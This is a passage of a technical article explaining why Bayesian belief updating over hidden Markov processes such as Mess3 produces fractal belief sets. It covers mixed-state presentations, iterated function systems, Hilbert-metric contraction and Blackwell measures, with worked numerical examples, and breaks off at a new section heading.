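# Why Bayesian belief updating over hidden Markov processes produces fractal sets

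## Hidden Markov processes and the beliefs of an observer

A hidden Markov model is a system that moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. Researchers use such models to recognise speech, read DNA sequences and follow epidemics. An observer who sees only the symbols can calculate the probability of each state and update it after each new symbol using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The observer's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state, so we can plot it as a point that moves with each new symbol.

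For some models the point visits only a few places. For others it covers a fractal, a figure that shows new detail at every magnification. The standard example is Mess3, a family of models with three states and three symbols. Its rules fit in a couple of sentences, yet when Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, plotted millions of an observer's beliefs about it, they got clusters made of ever smaller clusters. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found nearly the same figure in the activations of a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, which they had trained only to predict Mess3's next symbol. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained sixteen more transformers and saw the fractal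 become sharper. The figure does not depend on a neural network, since applying Bayes' rule to Mess3 by hand gives the same points.

### States, symbols and matrices

A hidden Markov model consists of a finite set of hidden states, a finite alphabet of symbols, and a labelled transition matrix T^(z) for each symbol z. The entry in row i and column j of T^(z) is the probability that a model in state i moves to state j and emits z. Adding these matrices over all symbols gives the transition matrix T, which contains the probabilities of moving between hidden states regardless of the symbol emitted. Each row of T sums to 1.

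The Zero-One-Random process, which Shai and colleagues use as an illustration, emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts over. It has three states, S0, S1 and SR. The matrix T^(0) has two non-zero entries: 1 for the move from S0 to S1, and 1/2 for the move from SR to S0. The matrix T^(1) also has two: 1 for the move from S1 to SR, and 1/2 for the move from SR to S0.

An observer who knows the matrices but has not yet seen a symbol usually takes the stationary distribution π as its initial belief. This distribution satisfies π = πT and gives the fraction of time the model spends in each state over a long run. Starting from π assumes that the model has already run long enough for its starting state not to matter. In the Zero-One-Random process, π is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

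### The update rule

The belief state is the observer's probability distribution over hidden states given the symbols so far, written here as a row vector η. It is also called a "mixed state" in computational mechanics, the theory of how much structure a process has and how much memory is needed to predict it.

The set of all possible beliefs is called a simplex. For two hidden states it is a line segment, since one probability fixes the other. For three it is an equilateral triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state and the centre represents equal probability for all three. If the triangle has a height of 1, the probability of each state is the perpendicular distance from the point to the side opposite that state's corner.

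Suppose the observer holds belief η and then sees symbol z. For each state j, multiply the probability of every possible current state i by the entry (i, j) of T^(z), and add up the products. The result is the probability that the model emitted z and landed in j. Doing this for all j at once is the matrix product ηT^(z). Its entries sum to less than 1 in general, because z was not the only possible symbol, so the observer divides by their total:

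η' = ηT^(z) / (ηT^(z)1)

The **1** in the denominator is a column of ones, and multiplying by it sums the entries. The denominator is the probability that an observer with belief η assigns to z before seeing it.

The older symbols do not appear in the formula because η already contains everything they imply about the hidden state. An observer can therefore discard each symbol after using it to update η, and keep only the current belief. But the updates must happen in order, since each one starts from the result of the one before.

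### Two updates in Mess3

At each step, a Mess3 model stays in its state with probability 1 − 2x and moves to each of the other two states with probability x. It then emits the resulting state's own symbol with probability α (alpha) and each of the other two symbols with probability (1 − α)/2. The parameter x can be between 0 and 1/2, and α between 0 and 1. When x is small, the model tends to stay in the same state, and when α is near 1, a symbol identifies the state well.

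The model emits a symbol after it moves, so entry (i, j) of T^(z) is the probability of moving from i to j times the probability that j emits z. Number both states and symbols 0, 1 and 2, and let x = 0.15 and α = 0.6. Marzen and Crutchfield plotted this setting, among others, and *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) later analyzed a trained transformer in detail at the same values. The model stays in its current state with probability 0.7. It emits the symbol that matches its state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. The rows of T^(0) are therefore (0.42, 0.03, 0.03), (0.09, 0.14, 0.03) and (0.09, 0.03, 0.14).

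The rules favour no state over another, so the observer starts from the uniform belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Say the first symbol is 0. Multiplying the uniform belief by T^(0) gives about (0.2, 0.067, 0.067), which sums to 1/3, and dividing by that sum gives

(0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

Now a 1 arrives. One can use T^(1) directly, but the arithmetic is easier to follow in two stages. First let the model move. The probability of state 0 falls from 0.6 to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the other two rise from 0.2 to 0.26. Then weight each state by its chance of emitting a 1, which is 0.2 for states 0 and 2 and 0.6 for state 1. That gives 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052, with a sum of 0.304. Dividing by the sum gives about

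(0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

The observer now considers state 1 most likely, and considers state 0 much more likely than state 2 only because of the earlier 0. If the symbols had come in the opposite order, the probabilities of states 0 and 1 would be swapped. The belief therefore depends on the order of the symbols as well as how often each occurred.

The stage in which the model moves replaces each probability p with x + (1 − 3x)p, and so multiplies every deviation from the uniform belief by 1 − 3x. Piotrowski and colleagues write ζ (zeta) for this number, which is 0.55 here.

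### Building the mixed-state presentation

An observer may want to know in advance every belief that could ever come up. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, give a procedure for listing them:

1. Solve π = πT and put π on the list as the first belief.
2. For a belief η on the list, compute the probability ηT^(z)1 of each symbol.
3. For each symbol that can occur, compute the updated belief.
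4. Draw an arrow from the old belief to the updated one, label it with the symbol and its probability, and add the updated belief to the list unless it is there already.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every new belief until no new ones turn up.

The beliefs and the arrows together form the mixed-state presentation, a hidden Markov model whose states are beliefs. It produces the same symbol sequences as the original model, with the same probabilities.

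For the Zero-One-Random process the procedure stops after seven beliefs:

| Belief (S0, S1, SR) | First reached after | Next belief on 0 | Next belief on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | no symbols | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | (1/3, 0, 2/3) |
| (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 0 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 1 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 10 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (0, 1, 0) | 00 | cannot occur | (0, 0, 1) |
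| (0, 0, 1) | 01 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) | 11 | (0, 1, 0) | cannot occur |

After at most three symbols, the observer knows the state for certain and continues to know it from then on. The four uncertain beliefs are transient, meaning that the observer never returns to one after leaving it. The belief set consists of the beliefs that keep recurring in the long run, together with their limit points. Here it contains only the three corners of the triangle.

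For Mess3 at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6 the procedure does not stop, so the list of beliefs has to be cut off somewhere. One symbol leads to three possible beliefs, two symbols to nine, and every further symbol triples the count. Marzen and Crutchfield's plot for this setting contains 2,391,484 beliefs, which is the number of symbol strings of length thirteen or less. The belief set can also be plotted from a single long run. *Divergent Predictive States: The Statistical Complexity Dimension of Stationary, Ergodic Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) plots Mess3 this way across its range of parameters, after discarding the first 50,000 beliefs as transients.

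### Why a finite generator can need infinitely many predictive states

Three hidden states can be enough to generate a sequence even when an observer needs infinitely many distinct beliefs to track it. This is because the hidden state can change at random in ways that the output doesn't clearly reveal, and the observer sees only the output.

A model is unifilar if its current state and the emitted symbol together determine its next state. The Zero-One-Random process is unifilar, so an observer who has found the state can follow it from then on. Mess3 is not unifilar when x and α lie strictly inside their ranges. Every entry of every labelled matrix is then positive, so any symbol can accompany a move from any state to any state. An observer told the exact state would be unsure of it again one step later. The mixed-state presentation, by contrast, is always unifilar, because the current belief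 and the emitted symbol determine the next belief.

A hidden Markov model can produce infinitely many beliefs even if it has only one state from which the same symbol can lead to two different states. Han and Marcus give an example in *Asymptotics for Entropy of Hidden Markov Processes*. Their model has states 1, 2 and 3, and the observer sees *a* in state 1 and *b* in states 2 and 3. From state 1, the model goes to state 2 with probability 2/3 and to state 3 with probability 1/3. It stays in state 2 with probability 2/3 and in state 3 with probability 1/3, and otherwise returns to state 1.

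After an *a*, the observer knows exactly which state the model is in. The first *b* after it leaves odds of 2 to 1 in favour of state 2. Each further *b* doubles the odds, because state 2 is twice as likely as state 3 to be followed by another *b*. After k *b*'s in a row, the odds are 2^k to 1. The probability that the next symbol is again a *b* rises from 5/9 to 3/5 to 17/27 and on toward 2/3, which it never reaches. The best predictor must therefore count the *b*'s since the last *a*, without limit, and needs a separate state for each count. The symbol sequence is not a Markov chain of any order, because no fixed number of recent symbols makes the earlier ones irrelevant. Jurgens and Crutchfield get an infinite sequence of beliefs from only two hidden states, in a model they call the Simple Nonunifilar Source.

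In that example, an *a* makes all earlier symbols irrelevant to the observer's forecast. Mess3 has no such symbol. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, an observer with belief η expects symbol z next with probability 0.26 + 0.22η_z, where η_z is the probability of the state whose own symbol is z. Two different beliefs therefore always give different forecasts. The beliefs also stay different after both are updated on the same symbol, because each T^(z) is invertible at this setting. For example, the chance of another 0 is about 0.422 after the string 00 and about 0.373 after 10. A difference further back has a smaller effect on the forecast, but the effect is never exactly zero.

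Computational mechanics uses the epsilon-machine as its standard for how many states prediction requires. The epsilon-machine is the smallest unifilar model that predicts a process as well as its whole past does. Its states, called causal states, are groups of pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future. Two pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol can still belong to different causal states. In the Zero-One-Random process, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under both the uniform belief and certainty that the process is in SR, but certainty about SR also implies that the symbol after it will be a 0.

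The recurring beliefs usually correspond exactly to the causal states, but not always, although Marzen and Crutchfield state the correspondence as a general rule. Jurgens and Crutchfield constructed a two-state model whose beliefs form an infinite fractal set even though its output is a series of biased coin tosses, which a one-state model predicts just as well. All those beliefs give the same forecast, so the epsilon-machine merges them into one state. In their 2020 paper, Jurgens and Crutchfield treat the minimality of infinite mixed-state presentations as an open question and propose checking whether each belief gives a different distribution over the next symbol. Mess3 passes this check at the setting above, where the next symbol is z with probability 0.26 + 0.22η_z, so an observer who merged any two of its beliefs would predict worse.

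### From Blackwell to computational mechanics

The mathematics goes back to the problem of computing a process's entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next symbol once the whole past is known. In 1948 Claude Shannon gave a formula that takes the uncertainty about the next symbol in each state and averages it over the states. This works for unifilar models but gives the wrong answer for other models, because the observer does not know the state.

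The statistician David Blackwell took up that harder case at a conference near Prague in November 1956, and his paper appeared in 1957. He averaged over beliefs instead of states:

H = −∫ Σ_a r_a(w) log r_a(w) dQ(w)

Here w is a belief, r_a(w) is the probability of symbol a under that belief, and Q is the long-run distribution of the belief, now called the Blackwell measure. Q measures how often the observer's belief visits each part of the simplex. Han and Marcus describe the formula as the integral of "a simple function with respect to a complicated measure". The measure is complicated because Q can be concentrated on a fractal. Blackwell also identified special cases in which the set of beliefs is finite or countable. In all other cases, according to *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022), the set is uncountably infinite.

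The term "mixed state", which Blackwell did not use, belongs to computational mechanics, a field that grew out of work on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the epsilon-machine in 1989, and by 1994 Crutchfield was studying processes for which it has infinitely many states. Riechers and Crutchfield (2017), in *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I*, treat belief updating as a dynamical system in its own right and derive measures of a process's predictability from it. The same year, Marzen and Crutchfield introduced Mess3 as a test case for how well a predictor can do if it lumps nearby beliefs together and keeps only finitely many. In 2020, Jurgens and Crutchfield worked without this lumping. They treated the symbols' updates as maps from the simplex to itself, applied in the random order in which the symbols occur, which let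 them use existing mathematical theory about fractals of this kind.

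## How Bayesian updates form an iterated function system

An iterated function system is a finite set of maps and a rule for picking one at each step. Belief updating is such a system, with one map for each symbol. A simpler system, which generates the Sierpinski triangle, shows why this can produce a fractal.

### The chaos game

In a procedure called the chaos game, a player numbers the corners of a triangle 0, 1 and 2 and marks a point anywhere inside it. The player then repeatedly picks a corner at random, moves the point halfway toward it, and marks the new position. After a few thousand moves, the marks form the Sierpinski triangle, which is a triangle without its middle quarter, where each of the three remaining triangles also lacks its middle quarter, and the pattern repeats at every scale.

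Each corner has its own map. The map f_0 moves every point halfway toward corner 0, so it turns the whole Sierpinski triangle S into a half-size copy at that corner. The other two maps do the same at their corners, and the three copies together make up the original figure:

S = f_0(S) ∪ f_1(S) ∪ f_2(S)

A point in the figure therefore stays in the figure whichever corner comes up. A point outside it gets closer with every move, because each map halves all distances. For example, a point that starts at the centre of the triangle is in the largest hole, and it moves to the centre of a smaller hole each time. It never lands exactly on the figure, but after ten moves it is about a thousand times closer than at the start, so programs that draw figures this way discard the first few points.

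One could instead apply all three maps to every point at each step, but then the number of points triples each time. The chaos game follows a single point, and the random choice of map at each step moves it all over the fractal. The two ways of plotting Mess3 in the previous section differ in the same way, since one goes through every string of up to thirteen symbols and the other follows one long run.

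### One map for each symbol

For each symbol z, the map f_z takes a belief η to the updated belief ηT^(z) / (ηT^(z)1). The observer applies f_z with probability p_z(η) = ηT^(z)1. Mess3 has three symbols, so it has three maps. Updating on a long sequence of symbols is a chaos game in which the symbols replace the randomly picked corners.

Each corner in the game above comes up a third of the time, but here the probabilities depend on the current belief. In Mess3 at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, symbol z has probability 0.26 + 0.22η_z. An observer who has just moved from the uniform belief to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) will see another 0 with probability 0.392, and a 1 or a 2 with probability 0.304 each. Mathematicians call an iterated function system place-dependent when its probabilities depend on the current point. The maps still take straight lines to straight lines, but unlike those of the chaos game, they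 shrink some parts of the triangle more than others because of the division.

The model emits symbols according to its hidden state, but the observer's belief η is enough to determine the next symbol's probability. Of all the occasions when the observer holds belief η, the model is in state i on a fraction η_i, so symbol z comes next on a fraction p_z(η). One can therefore simulate the beliefs without simulating the hidden states, by repeatedly drawing a symbol z with probability p_z(η) and updating η.

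Physicists used iterated function systems to compute entropies before anyone applied them to Mess3. In 1996, *Coherent States Measurement Entropy* used them to compute an entropy that arises in quantum measurement. In 2000, *Entropy computing via integration over fractal measures*, by Słomczyński, Kwapień and Życzkowski, computed entropies for a range of classical and quantum systems by averaging over the fractal distributions that the maps produce. In 2006, Rezaeian's *Hidden Markov Process* represented hidden Markov models as iterated function systems, for the case where every state can emit every symbol. Jurgens and Crutchfield later extended the approach to a broader class, including models whose matrices contain zeros.

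### Why the belief set is self-similar

Call the belief set B. Every belief in B arises from another belief in B through an update on some symbol, so it lies in the image of B under one of the maps. Conversely, updating a belief in B on any symbol that can occur gives another belief in B. With k symbols, numbered from 1 to k, this means that

B = f_1(B) ∪ … ∪ f_k(B)

Jurgens and Crutchfield print an intersection sign instead of a union sign, evidently by mistake. For instance, no point lies in all three of the copies that make up the Sierpinski triangle.

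For Mess3, the equation means that the belief set B consists of three smaller, distorted copies of itself. The copy f_0(B) contains the beliefs of observers whose latest symbol was a 0. Since B consists of three copies, f_0(B) consists of three smaller ones, one for each symbol that could have come before the 0. Repeating the argument n times divides B into 3^n copies. Each piece, however small, is an image of the whole, so the set is self-similar.

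Whether B is a fractal depends on whether the maps' copies of B leave gaps, and therefore on how much the maps shrink the set. The equation alone is not enough, because sets that are not fractals can also be unions of smaller copies of themselves. A line segment, for example, is the union of its two halves. The three corners that form the belief set of the Zero-One-Random process also satisfy the equation, if each map is applied only where its symbol can occur.

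### Transition and evidence

The Mess3 update in the previous section has two steps. The transition step replaces η with ηT, and the evidence step weights each state by its likelihood (its chance of emitting the observed symbol) and rescales the result. An update can be split this way when the symbol depends only on the state the model has just entered. Carli and Sepulchre (2015), in *On the Projective Geometry of Kalman Filter*, use the same split to study the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements.

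Some authors, including Rezaeian and Feng and Meng (2026) in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, record the observer's belief about the next hidden state, after the transition step rather than after the evidence step. The steps alternate in the same way, but the resulting set looks different. In Mess3 it is a copy of B shrunk toward the centre of the triangle by the factor ζ, which is 0.55 at x = 0.15.

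The transition step pulls beliefs together, since it multiplies every difference between two Mess3 beliefs by ζ. The evidence step can push them apart again. Suppose one observer knows that the model is in state 0, while another has only seen a very long run of 0s, which leads to the belief (9/11, 1/11, 1/11). After the transition step they hold (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the next symbol is a 1, the evidence step takes them to about

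(0.538, 0.346, 0.115) and (0.429, 0.429, 0.143).

Their probabilities for state 0 differed by 0.10 before the evidence step and differ by 0.11 after it.

At other settings, the stretching can outweigh the shrinking. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.75, consider the belief (0, 1/2, 1/2) and another very close to it that gives state 0 a small probability. If the next symbol is a 0, the full update moves these two beliefs about 8% further apart. A proof that every update brings beliefs closer together therefore cannot use ordinary distance.

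### Hilbert's projective distance

A different measure of distance solves the problem. For two beliefs η and θ, Hilbert's projective distance is

d(η, θ) = log [ max_i (η_i/θ_i) / min_i (η_i/θ_i) ]

This distance measures the two observers' largest disagreement about the odds between any two states. In the example, just after the transition step, one observer considers state 0 to be 4.67 times as likely as state 1, and the other considers it 3 times as likely. These odds differ by a factor of 1.56, the largest for any pair of states, so the distance is log 1.56, or about 0.44.

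The evidence step does not change this distance. It multiplies η_i and θ_i by the same likelihood, which cancels in the ratio η_i/θ_i. Dividing each belief by its total then multiplies all the ratios by one common factor, which cancels when the largest ratio is divided by the smallest. After both observers see the 1 in the example, one puts the odds of state 0 against state 1 at 1.56 to 1 and the other at 1 to 1, so their odds still differ by a factor of 1.56.

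*Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (Cohen and Fausti, 2023) describes each belief by the logarithms of its probabilities, ignoring any constant added to all of them. In these coordinates, the evidence step, which multiplies by likelihoods, shifts every belief by the same vector. A Mess3 update therefore first shrinks the belief set and then shifts it to one of three places, depending on the symbol. The maps of the chaos game do much the same, since moving halfway toward a corner halves the figure and then shifts it.

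The distance between a belief that rules out a state and one that does not is infinite. Evidence alone cannot make it finite, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood. But a single transition step in Mess3 does make it finite, since at x = 0.15 the step leaves every state with a probability of at least 0.15.

The transition step never increases the distance. To see why, write the new ratio for state j as

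(ηT)_j / (θT)_j = Σ_i w_ij (η_i/θ_i), where w_ij = θ_i T_ij / (θT)_j

For each j the weights w_ij sum to 1, so the new ratio is a weighted average of the old ones and lies between the old minimum and maximum. If every entry of T is positive, each average includes all the old ratios, so the new minimum and maximum are closer together than the old ones. *Estimate exponential memory decay in Hidden Markov Model and its applications* (2017) uses Hilbert's distance because a transition matrix with positive entries always reduces it but can increase some other distances.

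### Birkhoff's formula

All the guaranteed contraction thus comes from the transition step. In 1957, the year Blackwell's paper appeared, the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff showed how large it must be. Let Δ be the greatest Hilbert distance between any two rows of T, which is also the greatest distance that can remain between two beliefs after a transition step:

Δ = log max_{i,j,k,l} (T_ik T_jl) / (T_il T_jk)

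Every transition step then multiplies the distance between two beliefs by at most

κ = tanh(Δ/4)

which is below 1 if every entry of T is positive.

For Mess3 with x up to 1/3, the largest ratio divides the probability of staying twice by the probability of moving twice, and equals (1 − 2x)²/x². Hence e^(Δ/2) = (1 − 2x)/x. Since tanh(Δ/4) = (e^(Δ/2) − 1)/(e^(Δ/2) + 1),

κ = ((1 − 2x) − x) / ((1 − 2x) + x) = (1 − 3x)/(1 − x)

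At x = 0.15 this is 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65. Each symbol therefore reduces the Hilbert distance between any two beliefs by at least 35%.

The parameter α does not appear in the bound. Jurgens and Crutchfield state Birkhoff's formula for each labelled matrix T^(z) instead of for T. For Mess3 both versions give the same bound, because the emission probabilities cancel. At x = 1/3 the bound is zero because the next hidden state does not depend on the current one, so the transition step makes all beliefs identical. Above 1/3 the formula becomes (3x − 1)/(1 − x), which rises to 1 at x = 1/2, where the model changes state at every step.

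Contraction in Hilbert's distance carries over to ordinary distance, because the ordinary distance between two beliefs is at most a constant times the Hilbert distance, as *Analyticity of Entropy Rate of Continuous-State Hidden Markov Chains* (2012) notes. More exactly, two beliefs at Hilbert distance d differ by at most tanh(d/4) in the probability of any state. With two states, the beliefs (p, 1 − p) and (1 − p, p) reach this bound. Cohen and Fausti prove that tanh(d/4) is also multiplied by at most κ at every step. It never exceeds 1, even for two observers who are certain of different states. So after two observers see the same n symbols, their probabilities for any state differ by at most κ^n, whatever beliefs they started from.

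This guarantee is conservative because κ is based on the pair of beliefs that the transition step brings together least. The table shows how a run of 0s narrows the possible beliefs in Mess3 at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6.

| Number of 0s in a row | Lowest possible probability of state 0 | Highest possible probability of state 0 | Difference | Guaranteed maximum κ^n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.346 | 0.875 | 0.529 | 0.647 |
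| 2 | 0.608 | 0.837 | 0.229 | 0.419 |
| 3 | 0.738 | 0.825 | 0.087 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.790 | 0.820 | 0.031 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.808 | 0.819 | 0.011 | 0.113 |

An observer who began by ruling out state 0 assigns it the lowest probability, and one who began certain of it assigns the highest. After five 0s, the two probabilities are almost equal. Both approach 9/11 (about 0.818), the only probability of state 0 that observing another 0 leaves unchanged.

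### One attractor and one Blackwell measure

Contraction implies that only one closed set can satisfy the self-covering equation. Suppose that two sets, A and B, both did. Every belief in A is the image of another belief in A, so for any n it can be reached from some belief in A by applying n maps. Applying the same maps in the same order to any belief in B gives a belief in B whose probabilities are within κ^n of those of the original belief in A. Since n can be arbitrarily large, B contains beliefs arbitrarily close to the original one, and because B is closed, it contains that belief too. The same reasoning with A and B exchanged shows that they are the same set, which is the attractor.

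The proof uses the maps but not the symbol probabilities, so changing how often each symbol occurs does not change the attractor, provided every symbol keeps a positive probability. It does change how often the belief visits each part of the attractor, which is given by the Blackwell measure. In Mess3 at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the two latest symbols are 00 in 13.1% of steps and 01 in 10.1%, so the belief lands more often in the copy for 00 than in the copy for 01.

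Proving that there is only one Blackwell measure is harder, because two runs of the system that start from different beliefs have different symbol probabilities and may pick different symbols. We can make two such runs of Mess3 at this setting pick the same symbol as often as their probabilities allow. At the first step, they match with probability at least 0.78. After n matching symbols, their beliefs differ by at most κ^n, and their next symbols differ with probability at most 0.22κ^n. This bound falls so quickly that the runs have a better than even chance of always matching. If they do pick different symbols, they again have a better than even chance of matching from then on. Eventually they match at every later step, so both runs visit each part of the attractor with the same long-run frequency. Jurgens and Crutchfield rely on a general theorem of this kind, which requires the maps to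 contract on average and the symbol probabilities not to vary too abruptly.

A companion theorem shows that the fraction of time a single long run spends in each part of the attractor converges to the Blackwell measure, whatever the starting belief. One can therefore estimate Blackwell's entropy integral by simulating one long sequence and averaging the uncertainty about the next symbol at each step. Jurgens and Crutchfield estimate that the number of steps needed for 1% accuracy is about 10,000 times the number over which successive beliefs remain correlated. Rezaeian instead averages the observer's uncertainty about the hidden state over the same measure and calls the result the estimation entropy.

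Contraction also limits rounding errors. Rounding a belief adds a small error, but the next update shrinks the errors already present. If each rounding moves the belief by a Hilbert distance of at most δ, the total error stays below δ/(1 − κ), which is about 2.8δ for Mess3 at x = 0.15. Feng and Meng use this to show how little memory prediction can require. In one of their examples, an alarm sounds with probability 0.1 in one hidden regime and 0.9 in the other, and the regime changes with probability 0.2 at each step. An observer restricted to 29 rounded beliefs can still estimate the probability of any future event, however distant, to within about 10%.

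### When matrices contain zeros

A zero in the transition matrix generally makes Δ infinite and κ equal to 1, so Birkhoff's formula no longer guarantees that a single step contracts. Several steps together sometimes still do. For example, Mess3 at x = 1/2 never stays in the same state, but it can be in any state after two steps, and the updates for pairs of symbols contract. Rezaeian gives a general condition. If some power of T has only positive entries and every state can emit every symbol, there is only one Blackwell measure, and every starting belief leads to it.

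Zeros in the labelled matrices cause more trouble. The map f_z is undefined at any belief that makes z impossible, and it may behave erratically nearby. Kochman and Reeds (2006), in *A simple proof of Kaijser's unique ergodicity result for hidden Markov α-chains*, tried to derive an earlier theorem, T. Kaijser's 1975 condition for a single Blackwell measure, from the standard results about iterated function systems. They were unable to, partly for this reason. They also describe a model in which updating does not contract at all. It has two states, and at each step it stays or switches with probability 1/2 each. The symbol reveals only whether it switched:

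- T^(0) has rows (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2).
- T^(1) has rows (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0).

Observing a 0 leaves the belief (u, v) unchanged, and observing a 1 changes it to (v, u). An observer who starts at (1/2, 1/2) stays there. One who starts at (0.9, 0.1) moves between that belief and (0.1, 0.9), and one who knows the state at the start always knows it. These three observers have different belief sets and different long-run distributions.

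Every entry of T is 1/2 in this model, so a transition step alone would make all beliefs identical. But the symbol depends on both the old and new states, so the update does not divide into a transition step followed by an evidence step. The bound computed from T alone does not apply to such models.

Blackwell conjectured that there is only one such measure whenever the hidden states can all be reached from one another. One of his own examples turned out to disprove this (Chigansky and van Handel, 2010, *A complete solution to Blackwell's unique ergodicity problem for hidden Markov chains*). Jurgens and Crutchfield argue that if the hidden chain is ergodic (loosely, if its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts), the map for a typical long string of symbols must be either constant or contracting. The model with the switching symbol contradicts this, because it is ergodic but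 every string of symbols either preserves the belief or swaps its two entries.

The correct condition for a unique Blackwell measure is that products of the labelled matrices, suitably rescaled, come arbitrarily close to a matrix of rank one. The rows of a rank-one matrix are all multiples of a single row, so it sends every belief it can act on to the same belief. The condition therefore requires some strings of symbols to bring observers with very different beliefs to nearly the same belief. Kochman and Reeds showed that the condition is sufficient, and Chigansky and van Handel proved that it is also necessary when the model has finitely many states and can get from each state to every other. Chigansky and van Handel also showed that uniqueness is equivalent to forgetting, meaning that an observer who starts with the wrong belief eventually agrees with one who starts with the right belief,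 as long as the mistaken observer has not ruled out the true starting state.

The Zero-One-Random process meets this condition even though its transition matrices contain many zeros. The string 00 can only end in state S1, so the product T^(0)T^(0) has a single non-zero entry and rank one. The process therefore has one Blackwell measure, which gives each corner of the triangle a weight of 1/3. But its hidden states follow a fixed cycle, so if an observer knows the initial state, their belief returns to the same corner every third step. The distribution of the belief at a given time then never settles, and only its average over time converges to the Blackwell measure. Chigansky and van Handel show that for models without such a cycle, the distribution itself converges if the Blackwell measure is unique.

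Checking products of arbitrarily many matrices can be difficult, so Chigansky and van Handel also list simpler tests. For a model with finitely many states, it is enough that no two beliefs give the same probabilities for all future symbols, which one can check with linear algebra. Mess3 passes this test at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6 because different beliefs already give different probabilities for the next symbol.

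### The address of a belief

An observer who starts at η and sees the symbols z_1, z_2, …, z_n ends at

f_{z_n}( … f_{z_2}(f_{z_1}(η)) … )

The map for the latest symbol acts last, so that symbol determines which of the large copies contains the belief. The symbol before it determines which smaller copy within that one contains the belief, and so on. Listing these copies from largest to smallest gives the belief's address, which is the sequence of recent symbols in reverse order.

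After a 0 and then a 1, for example, the belief lies in the large copy for 1, and within that, in the smaller copy for 0. Each additional known symbol narrows the possible beliefs. In Mess3 at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, if we know only that the latest symbol was a 1, the probability of state 1 is between 0.346 and 0.875. If we also know that the symbol before it was a 0, the range narrows to between 0.404 and 0.707. The latest sixteen symbols determine every probability to within 0.001, so older symbols have no visible effect on a plot with that resolution.

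Each new symbol goes to the front of the address and pushes every earlier symbol down to a finer scale. The belief can therefore jump from one large copy of the set to another at every step, while its exact position within the copy still encodes the older history.

If the history extends back without end, the cells shrink to a single point. Each infinite past then leads to exactly one belief, whatever the observer believed at the beginning, and the attractor is the set of all these beliefs. Blackwell defined the measure as the distribution of the belief given the entire infinite past. Different pasts can still lead to the same belief if the copies touch or overlap.

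## When the belief set is finite or countable

The belief set is finite if all possible pasts lead to the same few beliefs in the long run. This happens when the symbols eventually reveal the hidden state, when every symbol's map is constant, or when all the symbols share one map. If only some of the maps are constant, the beliefs can form an infinite sequence that converges to a single point.

### Symbols that reveal the state

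Travers and Crutchfield (2010), in *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources*, call a string of symbols a synchronising word if an observer who has seen it knows the current hidden state for certain. If a unifilar model has finitely many states that can all be reached from one another, a single synchronising word is enough to make its belief set finite. The model is certain to produce the word eventually, and from then on the observer always knows the state, as in the Zero-One-Random process. The belief then moves only among the corners of the simplex, so the belief set has one point for each hidden state.

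One of their examples is the Even Process, which has two states. In state 1, the model either emits a 0 and stays, with probability p, or emits a 1 and moves to state 2. In state 2, it emits a 1 and returns to state 1, so the number of 1s between two 0s is always even. After a 0, the model must be in state 1. For p = 1/2, the belief alternates between π = (2/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2) until the first 0, and the probability that no 0 has appeared halves with every two symbols. The process has four possible beliefs, these two transient ones and the recurring beliefs (1, 0) and (0, 1).

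Travers and Crutchfield prove that the probability of still being unsure of the state falls exponentially in every finite epsilon-machine that has a synchronising word. They also give a test for whether such a word exists, which compares the states two at a time. Each pair must have either a string that the model can emit from only one of the two states, or a string that takes both to the same state. If every pair passes, one can build a synchronising word by starting with all states as candidates and adding strings that each eliminate a candidate or merge two, until only one is left.

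Even when the belief set is finite, prediction can require symbols from arbitrarily far in the past. If the last thousand symbols of the Even Process are all 1s, those symbols alone are not enough to determine which state the model is in. An observer who has updated after every symbol still knows the state, because the belief depends on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. James, Mahoney and colleagues (2010) surveyed finite epsilon-machines in *The Many Roads to Synchrony* and found that most of them have this unlimited dependence on the past.

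One method ignores probabilities and tracks only which states are still possible. A model with n states has at most 2^n − n − 1 sets of two or more possible states, so the method always stops. A procedure that lists beliefs may not stop, even for a model with a synchronising word, because one set of possible states can correspond to infinitely many beliefs.

For example, suppose a model emits *a* or *b* with probability 1/2 each in state A, and *a* with probability 1/4 or *c* with probability 3/4 in state B. An *a* leaves the state unchanged, and the other two symbols switch it. The first *b* or *c* reveals the state. Before that, every *a* doubles the odds in favour of A, which start at 3 to 2 and rise to 3 to 1, 6 to 1, 12 to 1 and so on. These beliefs are transient, so the belief set is still just the two corners.

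### Thirty-six beliefs from five hidden states

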